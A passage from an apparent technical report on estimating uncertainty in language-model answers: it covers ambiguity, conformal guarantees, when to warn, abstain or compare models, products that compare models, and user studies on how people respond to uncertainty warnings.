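| Probability of "Elsa" | Probability of "Anna" | Entropy of the model's answers | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
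| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

The model with more varied answers has no epistemic uncertainty, while the more consistent model has a lot. Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that, for any prediction over K possible answers, one true distribution would make the epistemic uncertainty zero and another would make it at least ln K. Which of them applies cannot be determined from the model's prediction alone.

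Ensembles have the same problem. Suppose three models are asked to name a medication for type 2 diabetes, and each always names the same suitable one, but no two models name the same one. Their mutual information is ln 3 (about 1.10), the highest possible value for three answers. But if the three medications are equally likely to be right, the average of the models' predictions matches the true distribution exactly, so the ensemble has no epistemic uncertainty.

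To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions and estimated the true distribution of answers to each from how often facts appear together in text. For *Frozen*, they counted 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna. They report that existing methods performed close to chance on these questions.

This result does not mean that the scores are near random at finding wrong answers. A model that always says "Elsa" has high epistemic uncertainty by this definition but never gives a wrong answer. A name's frequency in text also doesn't determine how good an answer it is. When Goloburda and colleagues counted any valid answer as right, most scores became less accurate but remained well above chance. TU was still informative in Hamidieh and colleagues' tests on AmbigQA, which includes many ambiguous questions.

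### Can a system allow for ambiguity?

One response is to estimate how ambiguous a question is and use the estimate when predicting errors. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones. A separate classifier estimates the probability a that a question is ambiguous, and the system combines the two predictions:

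predicted error score = (1 − a) × clear-question prediction + a × ambiguous-question prediction

For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, this raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51. One example is the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which has at least two valid answers: 256 levels in total, or 21 before the difficulty stops increasing. A predictor based on semantic entropy alone estimated a 73.8% chance of error. A second version of the method, which adjusts the error score according to the estimated ambiguity, estimated 0.0%.

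Recognizing ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of these gains. The classifier's estimated probability of ambiguity was 0.53 for the Pac-Man question and 0.44 for a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet, a small difference for such a large change in predicted error. When the researchers replaced the classifier's estimates with the true labels, the PRR on AmbigQA reached only 0.47. If ambiguity were the main source of the gain, the true labels should have helped at least as much as the estimates.

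Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a continuous probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Another possible explanation is that the classifier provides other information about errors, because it uses more features of the model's output than semantic entropy alone. A fairer test adds the classifier to a predictor that already uses all six of their uncertainty measures. This raised the PRR on AmbigQA from 0.555 to 0.571, while adding the true labels raised it to 0.575. The improvement is real but small, and all six measures come from a single model.

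Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, measure ambiguity without looking at answers at all. Earlier methods generate several clarified versions of a question, answer each one and measure how much the answers differ. Nahum and colleagues show that this can go wrong in two ways:

- Different readings can produce the same answer, which hides the ambiguity. The tallest building in the world may be the same whether the user means the highest tip or the highest occupied floor.
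- Equivalent readings can produce different answers because the model lacks knowledge or is sensitive to wording. A clear question then looks ambiguous.

Their method asks a model for clarified versions of a question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. It can weight the groups by how likely each reading is. For example, "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" could refer to American, Canadian or Australian money. Three equally likely readings give an entropy of 1.10, but if the American one has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.39.

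Averaged over three benchmarks, this approach detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that use answers. The gain is modest, but the method generated 4 to 26 times less text. It could help with the question about *The Office*, because a system could specify the American series before comparing the models' answers. The question about desert animals has only one reading, so the method does not help there, and Nahum and colleagues exclude such cases.

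### Can aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty be separated?

One argument against separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is that a model's prediction alone cannot reveal how much of its uncertainty is epistemic, as Tomov and colleagues prove. Their diabetes example shows that mutual information cannot reveal this either. The two categories also fit language poorly. Aleatoric uncertainty is meant to be irreducible, but a clarifying question removes the uncertainty about *The Office*. Goloburda and colleagues therefore distinguish between missing knowledge, several valid answers and ambiguous input, because each calls for a different response from the system.

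Recognizing ambiguity also takes knowledge. A model that has never encountered the British series won't suggest it as a possible reading, so it will underestimate the ambiguity. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that failures to generate the right clarifications also affect their method.

The argument for separating the two kinds of uncertainty is that these problems only concern how to measure them. Tomov and colleagues' proof relies on a formula that divides total uncertainty exactly into two parts. The proof rules out estimating those parts from the prediction alone, but a system can use other information, such as a list of possible readings or human judgments about which answers are acceptable. Nahum and colleagues report that their ambiguity estimates correlate much less with epistemic uncertainty than answer-based estimates do. Even an imperfect separation would be useful, since a better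 model can supply a missing fact but cannot determine which series a user means.

Both arguments can be right. The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty makes sense once someone has specified the question and the acceptable answers, but the AU and EU scores do not include that information, so they cannot establish which kind is present.

The classical entropy split would work better if each model spread its probability across all the acceptable answers. Three models that each divided their probability equally among the three diabetes medications would have a mutual information of zero. Post-training instead concentrates probability on one answer, so models that favor different acceptable answers can look as if they confidently disagree. Training models to give more varied answers might help, but the evidence so far is weak. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested versions of Llama and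 Qwen trained this way and found that the models' errors were only marginally easier to predict.

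## When should a system warn, abstain or ask for help?

To act on an uncertainty score, a system needs to estimate how often answers with that score are wrong, and how the harm from an error compares with the effort of preventing it. It can do this without knowing which kind of uncertainty produced the score.

To estimate the error rate, a developer has experts label answers to questions from the intended use, then works out the share that are wrong at each level of the score. Suppose answers at some level are wrong with probability p, an error that reaches the user costs L, and checking an answer costs c. A check is worthwhile when

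p × L > c

or, equivalently, when p is greater than c/L. If a check takes five minutes and an undetected error wastes thirty, checking pays off when the probability of error is above 5/30, or about 17%. This assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks find only two thirds of errors, the threshold rises to 25%.

### A case with 1,000 confident answers

Imagine 1,000 answers that the reference model repeated in every sample, of which 100 are wrong. Self-consistency can't rank these answers, so the system counts how many of four auxiliary models disagree with each one. The numbers are invented:

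| Auxiliary models that disagree | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 18 | 3% |
| One | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| Two | 115 | 25 | 22% |
| Three or four | 80 | 35 | 44% |

With a threshold of 17%, the system should flag an answer when at least two auxiliary models disagree. It then flags 195 answers, including 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 135 of the 900 right ones (15%), so only 31% of the warnings are on wrong answers. Of the 805 unflagged answers, 40 (about 5%) are wrong.

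A system whose warnings are mostly false alarms can still save time. Without any checks, the 100 errors waste 50 hours. Checking the flagged answers takes about 16 hours, and the remaining errors waste another 20, for a total of 36. Checking everything would take 83 hours. The 36-hour total assumes users check every flagged answer, which they may not do.

If an error wasted three hours instead of thirty minutes, the threshold would fall below 3%, and users should check every answer, even when all the models agree.

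The same flag can also call for different decisions when the error rate changes. Here it still catches 60% of wrong answers and hits 15% of right ones:

| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | Warnings | Share of warnings that are correct | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 155 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 195 | 31% | 5% |
| 480 | 366 | 79% | 30% |

With the 17% threshold, the system in the top row should not warn at all, because even a flagged answer is very probably right. In the bottom row, which uses the error rate of gpt-4.1's highly consistent answers on GPQA, users should check the unflagged answers too.

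This is why the labels have to come from the intended use. The developer also needs many of them, because measuring a 5% error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points takes roughly 800.

### What does it cost to abstain?

A system that abstains loses right answers along with wrong ones. In the case above, abstaining on the flagged answers would prevent 60 errors but withhold 135 right answers. That is worthwhile only if an error does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

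The trade-off also depends on which score the system uses to choose the questions it declines. Hamidieh and colleagues measured accuracy when a system declines the most uncertain fifth of questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, 69.2% of the remaining answers were right using TU and 66.2% using AU. Out of every 100 questions, a system would decline 20 and give about 55 right answers and 25 wrong ones using TU, or 53 right and 27 wrong using AU. TU gave higher accuracy than AU on eight of the ten tasks at this setting, though the gain was largest on HotpotQA.

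### Which response suits which combination?

A system can do more than warn or stay silent. Each combination of self-consistency and agreement has different likely causes, so each calls for a different response:

| Self-consistency | Auxiliary models | Usual response | Response if an error would be costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Agree | Answer | Look up the main claim anyway |
| High | Disagree | Look the matter up, and show the competing answers if no source settles it | Pass it to a person |
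| Low | Agree | Give the answer the auxiliary models share, marked as uncertain | Look the matter up |
| Low | Disagree | Ask the user to clarify if the question has several readings; otherwise look it up or decline | Pass it to a person |

When a model gives the same answer consistently but other models disagree, the system should usually get evidence from outside the models. For example, a short program can determine whether 3691 is prime by trying every prime up to 59, while another language model would only add an answer that might be wrong. Without such evidence, the system should not simply adopt the other models' answer.

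Some disagreements need no warning. If the models name different desert animals, the system can list them as alternatives. If their answers about *The Office* differ because one series is British and the other American, it can ask which one the user means. Asking doesn't help when the question is clear and the models lack the fact. To decide when to ask, a system could use a method like that of Nahum and colleagues, which looks for different readings of the question.

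Passing questions to a person works only if there are enough people to review them. Suppose staff can review 80 of the 1,000 answers. If they take the 80 on which three or four auxiliary models disagree, they will see 35 errors, compared with about 8 in a random 80. They also need to see the conflicting answers, because they can't work out what to check from a score alone.

### Why agreement is not verification

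In the invented case, 40 of the 805 unflagged answers are wrong. If the system marked all 805 as "verified", it would mislabel those 40, and users would have less reason to check the errors that both repeated sampling and the comparison had missed.

The label would be much less reliable on hard questions. When Ding compared gpt-4.1 with each of three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, each pair agreed on between 22 and 29 of them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10 of the shared answers were wrong, or between 34% and 45%. With Claude Opus 4.7, 6 were wrong, or between 21% and 27%. All four models missed the same six questions. The sample is small and some of the answer keys may be faulty, but these error rates are far too high for a label that implies someone has checked the answer.

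Some products use agreement between models to decide whether an answer is true. Foroudian's *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* describes an app that queries models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and reduces errors by accepting only information supported by consensus. This kind of filter lets through errors that the models share and can remove a correct answer that only one model gives. In the Colombian law benchmark, for example, only one of 15 models correctly answered the question about a 2024 court ruling.

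A system can still report agreement as a plain fact, such as "Four other models gave the same answer." It should use the word "verified" only for claims it has checked against a reliable source or by calculation.

### What do conformal methods guarantee?

A threshold based on past error rates comes with no promise about future answers. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that provide a limited one. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard version:

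1. Collect N questions with known right answers.
2. Give each right answer a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse the answer fits the model's prediction.
3. Choose a permitted failure rate α. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new question, output every possible answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The resulting set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 labeled questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its right answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

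The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the labeled questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from the same stream of questions satisfy this condition. The model does not have to be accurate. A poor model produces larger sets of answers, and a set containing both "Yes" and "No" is a warning.

On open questions, a system can't score every possible answer, so it has to choose from the ones it sampled. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) therefore guarantees coverage only when the permitted failure rate is above a minimum risk level. If the right answer is missing from the samples on 12% of questions, the system can't include it more than 88% of the time, however it chooses among them. In the extreme case, a confident error, all ten samples contain the same wrong answer, so the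 set has one member and looks precise. Adding the auxiliary models' answers to the candidates would help whenever one of them is right.

### Guarantees for systems that can abstain

When a system can abstain, it matters whether a guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions or only of the questions answered. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 200 and gets 50 of those wrong. It has answered only 5% of all questions wrongly, but 25% of the answers it gave are wrong.

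*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) derives the more useful kind of guarantee, on the share of given answers that are right, and another on the share of questions answered. In a test with a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on simple factual questions, both shares were above their guaranteed levels over a wide range of thresholds. According to the paper, a high level of correctness depends on a confidence score that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

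Conformal methods choose a threshold, but they don't improve the ranking of answers. All 1,000 confident answers have a self-consistency of 1, so a threshold on self-consistency accepts all of them or none. With that score, no amount of labeled data can bring the error rate among accepted answers below 10%. Comparing models changes the ranking, so the system can accept 805 answers with an error rate of 5%.

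### Why an average guarantee can fail for confident answers

The standard guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all questions but not necessarily for the disputed ones. The 1,000 confident answers exactly meet a target of at least 90% right, but only 69% of the 195 disputed answers are right, compared with 95% of the rest.

The same kind of imbalance occurs in practice. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction* calibrated the standard method jointly on questions about inventions and landmarks. The method met the target on average but not evenly across the two categories, while an adaptive version came much closer to the target in each. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) found that its conformal classifier often fell well short of the target on hard or less common classes, such as questions whose right answer was "false". Calibrating each class separately reduced the shortfall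 but didn't eliminate it.

A developer could calibrate disputed and undisputed confident answers separately in the same way, though each group would need enough labels of its own. According to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), an exact guarantee for every individual question is impossible with a finite sample unless strong assumptions are made, so dividing the questions into ever smaller groups would not lead to one.

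Even the average guarantee can fail if new questions differ from the labeled ones, for example because users ask about another subject, or if the developer updates the model. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on separate labeled data but does not claim a conformal guarantee, citing such shifts as a reason. Changing how the system runs the models can also break the guarantee, for example if the auxiliary models answered separately when the developer set the threshold but can now see each other's replies.

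A system can cope with change by continually adjusting its threshold. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) does this with partial feedback, such as a user's reaction to the one answer shown. The method treats thresholds as options in a bandit problem, where a program gets feedback only on the option it picks. It also uses what feedback on one threshold reveals about others. If a user reports an error in an answer with an uncertainty score of 0.3, every threshold above 0.3 would have let that error through. The method's weakness with confident errors is that users may not notice them. Someone who has to ask whether 3691 is prime may well accept the wrong answer "No", and the system would then treat its threshold as correct.

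### When should a system consult other models?

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions and has four auxiliary models. The table counts calls, where one call produces one answer from one model:

| Policy | Calls | Errors it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from all five models every time | 5,000 | Errors that all five share |
| All five models on the 100 questions with the highest stakes, one model on the rest | 1,400 | Errors on the other 900 questions |
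| Ten samples from the reference model, then the four others on the 400 least consistent questions | 11,600 | Errors that the reference model repeats consistently |
| Two models every time, then the other three on the 300 questions where the two differ | 2,900 | Errors that the first two share |

Staging by self-consistency requires the most calls of the policies here, because measuring self-consistency takes more calls than querying the other models once. This policy makes sense if the system already draws repeated samples for another reason, or if the auxiliary models are much larger than the reference model. The price of a call differs between models, so a practical comparison of the policies should use money or computing time instead of the number of calls.

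Delay depends on whether the models run at the same time. If the five models take 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12 seconds, running them in parallel takes 12 seconds, and one after another takes 34. The system could show the reference model's answer after 4 seconds and add a warning later, but by then the user may have acted on the answer. Staged policies are quick for most questions and slower for those that need a second round.

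Restricting comparison to high-stakes questions fits the cost rule, since a larger L justifies more checking. But high stakes can be hard to recognize. "Can I eat grapefruit?" is a harmless question for most people, but grapefruit interacts dangerously with some medicines. A system can treat all questions on certain subjects, such as diet and medication, as high-stakes and let users request a comparison for anything else. It should not use the reference model's confidence to choose which questions to compare.

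A staged policy that accepts self-consistent answers without comparing them across models, as the one by Xue and colleagues does, would accept all 1,000 answers in the invented case. All 100 errors would reach the user, including the 60 that a comparison would have flagged. If the budget requires such a policy, the developer can at least compare a random tenth of the self-consistent answers. That would flag only about 6 of the errors, but expert labels for the same sample would show how often the accepted answers are wrong.

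Sending doubtful questions to a larger model can fail as well, as it did in Ding's routing simulation.

### Products that compare models' answers

At least two large products now compare models for the user, both called Model Council. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, launched the first on February 5, 2026. According to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*, the user picks three models, each answers independently, and another component compiles a table of where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them mentions. The user can also open each full answer. At launch, only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan could use it.

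LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026) lists GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 among the available models and reproduces Perplexity's announcement, which promises a "more accurate, higher-confidence answer". The article itself cautions that answers take longer and that agreement can make a result look more reliable than it is.

Microsoft's version, Model Council, is part of Researcher, the agent in its Copilot assistant that writes research reports. It is open only to members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program. Microsoft says Model Council gives the same question to a GPT model and a Claude model at the same time, keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. Keeping the full reports is sensible because a summary written by a model can leave out or misstate a conflict.

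Both products, as described, collect one response from each model, so they can't distinguish a firm disagreement from ordinary variation between runs. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, two runs of that model will differ 48% of the time.

The published evidence of accuracy is for a different Researcher mode, Critique, in which GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it before the user sees it. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* reports Critique's result on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields that measures accuracy, completeness and objectivity. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the original DRACO study. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 11 points.

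That is a clear lead, but it doesn't measure what the second model adds, because the comparison is with another company's product that differs in much more than the review step. A direct test would run Researcher on the same tasks with and without Critique. Microsoft also took the other systems' scores from the earlier study. The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly* notes that the comparison leaves out OpenAI's newer Deep Research system.

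A search in October 2026 found no published accuracy figures for either Model Council, though it may have missed some. The most useful figures would be the error rates for claims the models agree on and for claims they disagree on, measured on the kinds of questions customers ask. With those two rates, a user could use the cost rule to decide which claims to check.

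## How do people respond to warnings about uncertain answers?

A warning can change how much people trust a system, how often they follow its right answers and how often they follow its wrong ones. These don't have to change together. People can say they trust a system less and still do what it suggests, and a warning that makes them doubt everything leads them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Decisions improve only if the errors people avoid outweigh the right answers they reject.

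In the experiments below, warnings usually made people follow fewer wrong answers, but often fewer right ones too. All of these experiments presented the answers as coming from a single AI system, so they provide only indirect evidence about showing users that models disagree.

### What do people infer from an answer without a warning?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how confident models were in their answers with how confident people were in those answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's usual explanation and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high,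 so the models got many of them wrong.

People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of only about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The usual explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in those probabilities.

In a second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was slightly lower for the long explanations (0.54) than for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]" (0.57).

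People also use other cues. In Colombatto and Fleming's *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, 506 participants in seven experiments watched humans and AI systems make perceptual choices and rated how confident each seemed. The ratings depended on response times and whether the agent was a human or an AI. According to Ракурс's *Люди переоцінюють надійність відповідей штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian press report on the research, faster answers seemed more confident, and AI systems seemed more confident than humans who gave the same answers. People also attributed more confidence to agents they believed were capable, even when that belief was unfounded.

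A slow answer can also make a good impression. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes an experiment in which people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for identical content. Those who waited longer rated the AI more favorably, apparently because they took the pause for careful thought. The delay did not change how they used the system. The two findings are compatible, since someone can seem both less certain and more careful. A system that takes extra time to query other models might therefore seem more reliable just because of the delay, whatever the comparison finds.

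### Does it help to match the wording to the model's confidence?

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues also varied the certainty expressed in the model's answers. "I am not sure" led to much lower confidence among participants than "I am somewhat sure", which led to lower confidence than "I am sure". People evidently understand such phrases, so a system could use the phrase that fits its own probabilities.

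The researchers used their existing data to estimate the effect of matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the cases in which the two happened to match, with "I am not sure" for low probabilities and "I am sure" for high ones. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment. The improvement appeared with all three models, although this was a simulation and not a trial of a system that adjusts its wording.

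Matched wording did not make participants' own answers more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, where they had to give a final answer after reading the model's. Most participants lacked the knowledge to correct the model, so knowing that an answer was doubtful was of limited use to them. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

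Matching the wording of an answer to the model's confidence would also fail on confident errors. If a model asked whether 3691 is prime gives "No" a probability of 0.99, its answer would include "I am sure", which would make the wrong answer more convincing.

How people respond to a warning depends heavily on its exact wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many opening phrases and measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with each one. Steyvers and colleagues describe its task as simulated trivia without real model outputs.

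| Opening phrase | Share of people who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "quite sure" are close in meaning, yet people's reliance on the answers differs by 40 percentage points. The published shares are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so some differences could be due to chance. Even so, developers can't assume that users will read a phrase as intended.

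### Do warnings lead to better decisions?

Microsoft's guidance for designers suggests first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" to reduce reliance on wrong answers. The guidance cites a 2023 experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet, and most people also saw answers from a fictional search engine, which were based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The search engine was right on four of the eight questions.

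One group saw AI answers with no expressions of uncertainty. For two other groups, half of the answers began with such an expression, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but…"). A fourth group worked without the AI.

| Group | Final answers that were right | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI without expressed uncertainty | 64% | 3.25 |
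| AI with first-person uncertainty | 73% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal uncertainty | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 74% | – |

First-person wording made answers significantly more accurate but made people less willing to use the system. The smaller gain in accuracy from impersonal wording could be due to chance. Neither wording changed how trustworthy people believed the system was, so a developer who measured only those beliefs would have missed both effects.

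The expressions of uncertainty were as likely to appear on right answers as on wrong ones, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They could still help by prompting people to check. With first-person wording, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers marked uncertain and 23% of the others. This may explain why accuracy improved here but not in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, where participants could rely only on their own knowledge and the model's answer.

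A breakdown by whether the AI was right shows what each wording gained and lost. The figures are the shares of people's final answers that were right:

| | AI right, no uncertainty expressed | AI right, uncertainty expressed | AI wrong, no uncertainty expressed | AI wrong, uncertainty expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person wording | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal wording | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

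The impersonal wording had a larger effect on wrong answers (a gain of 15.2 points, compared with 8.4) but also did more damage on right ones (a loss of 11.7 points, compared with 3.0). Whether a warning raises accuracy overall therefore depends on how many of the flagged answers are wrong. If that share is p, the warning helps when

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

With these figures, a first-person warning raises accuracy when more than 26% of flagged answers are wrong, and an impersonal one when more than 43% are. In the previous section's invented example, 31% of flagged answers were wrong, so first-person warnings would raise accuracy on those answers by about half a percentage point, while impersonal ones would lower it by more than three. The estimates are too uncertain for the exact thresholds to matter, but they show that warnings with many false alarms can make decisions worse.

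### What happens when people see conflicting answers?

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The participants gave a first answer, read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant and then answered questions about what they had read. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the one in most of the passages they then read. It shows how many switched to the majority answer:

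| Passages | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three that agreed | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Three, split two to one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Conflict between the passages made people less willing to follow the majority, but by the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong, so it didn't help them choose correctly. Some participants said they had counted how many passages supported each answer. Others picked the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or the one that fitted what they already believed.

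Conflict did make people read more carefully. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for how many passages were right, people who had read two conflicting passages scored higher on the comprehension questions. Three passages brought no such benefit, perhaps because there was too much to read. Conflict also lowered people's opinion of the AI's abilities. These results all come from a single question, and some participants thought the passages conflicted because the AI had become confused. People might react differently to conflict between separate models, and could find a majority of independent systems more persuasive.

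An answer can also conflict with its own explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, with answers from a fictional model that was right half the time. One wrong answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction, and 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent.

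Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers did not choose which ones, so the difference could partly reflect the questions. A contradiction within an answer also gives readers more information than disagreement between models does, because they can do the arithmetic and see which claim fails.

The main comparison in this experiment was between answers with and without explanations and sources. The table shows how often people agreed with the model:

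| What accompanied the answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced agreement only with wrong ones. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the links that models provide.

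This is a better result than in the Nobel experiment, where conflict reduced agreement with both right and wrong answers. It suggests that a warning about disagreement should come with something that can settle the question. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024) also suggests this. In its experiment, people saw a model's arguments for and against a claim together. They relied less on wrong explanations than when they saw only one side, but did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine.

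### Which format suits a warning about disagreement?

A percentage looks precise but is easy to get wrong. If four of five models answer "Yes", the probability that "Yes" is right is not necessarily 80%, because the models can share errors. A system should show a percentage only if its developers have measured how often answers with a similar level of disagreement are wrong. Microsoft gives "I am 60% confident that…" as an example of suitable wording, but none of the experiments described here compared percentages with words.

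A warning can state the disagreement directly, for example "Four other models gave a different answer." People interpret "fairly sure" and "quite sure" differently, and reporting a count instead of a level of confidence avoids this problem. Users may still read too much into the count, as some of the vote-counters in the Nobel experiment did.

Highlighting would be most useful in a long answer, where a warning on the whole text doesn't show the reader what to check. According to Kim and Vaughan's team, some kinds of information helped people rely on answers appropriately in earlier experiments with highlighting and verbal expressions of uncertainty, and others didn't. Claims are also difficult to match across models, and readers might assume that the unmarked text is correct.

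Showing competing answers side by side gives readers the most information, but also the most to read. The results for two and three passages are a reason to show short answers rather than several full responses. If four auxiliary models agree with each other, the system can show their common answer once, next to the reference model's.

| Format | Evidence from users | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Not compared with words in these experiments | False precision |
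| Sentence in words | Less reliance on wrong answers, and often on right ones | Users may interpret similar phrases differently |
| Highlighted passages | Mixed | Unmarked text may look correct |
| Competing answers | More careful reading with two passages, but no better choice of which to follow | Too much to read; users may count votes |

For most short answers, the best warning seems to be a sentence that gives the competing answer and a way to check it. These two parts helped in separate experiments, but none of those experiments tested them together.

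### Do people get used to warnings?

Warning fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing many of them, especially false ones. These experiments can't measure it well because they lasted a single session and people saw at most 40 answers. Frequent warnings may also drive people away from a system before they learn to ignore them. In the medical experiment, the system expressed uncertainty about half of its answers, and one participant called it "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it".

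Many people do not check answers even without fatigue. In the experiment by Kim and Vaughan's team, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and people opened one for only 26% of the answers that included sources. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't.

In the previous section, checking all 195 flagged answers saved about 14 hours out of 50. If users checked only 26% of them, chosen at random, the saving would fall to less than 4 hours. A false alarm takes five minutes to check and may also make the user less likely to check the next flagged answer.

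Paying people to be accurate helps only a little, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The 2026 experiment it describes deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Using the AI lowered people's accuracy from 27% to 9%, and the share who admitted that they didn't know from 44% to 3%. Payment raised these figures to only 16% and 8%. Warnings have to overcome this readiness to accept an answer, so developers should reserve them for cases where a check is likely to be worth the effort.

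### Does an answer without a warning look certified?

Once a system warns about some answers, users may conclude that it has checked the rest. A participant in the medical experiment wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

That experiment allows a rough test of whether the absence of a warning makes wrong answers more convincing. People who saw some warnings did no worse on wrong answers without one than people who never saw any. When the AI was wrong, the group without warnings gave the right answer 33% of the time. For wrong answers without a warning, the figure was 33% in the impersonal group and 44% in the first-person group. But there were only four such questions, and the warnings appeared at random. Users of a system with accurate warnings might learn over time to put more trust in answers without one.

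Telling users that models agree is probably riskier than telling them nothing. In the Nobel experiment, 15 of the 16 people who started with the right answer abandoned it after reading two or three passages that gave the same wrong answer. A message such as "All five models agree" could have a similar effect. Since models often share errors, a system that reports agreement should add that it has not checked the answer against a source.

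### A sample warning

A warning should give the models' answers, explain what their disagreement implies and describe how to check them. It should not call the reference model's answer "probably wrong" unless the developer has measured the error rate for similar cases. The warning can state that at least one answer is wrong only if the question has a single right answer. If several answers could be acceptable, it should say so instead.

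For the invented case in which one model repeatedly answers "No" to "Is 3691 a prime number?" and four others answer "Yes", the warning could read:

> **Other models disagree with this answer.** This model answered "No" all ten times. Four other models answered "Yes". At least one of these answers is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. You can check with a prime-number calculator before you rely on either answer.
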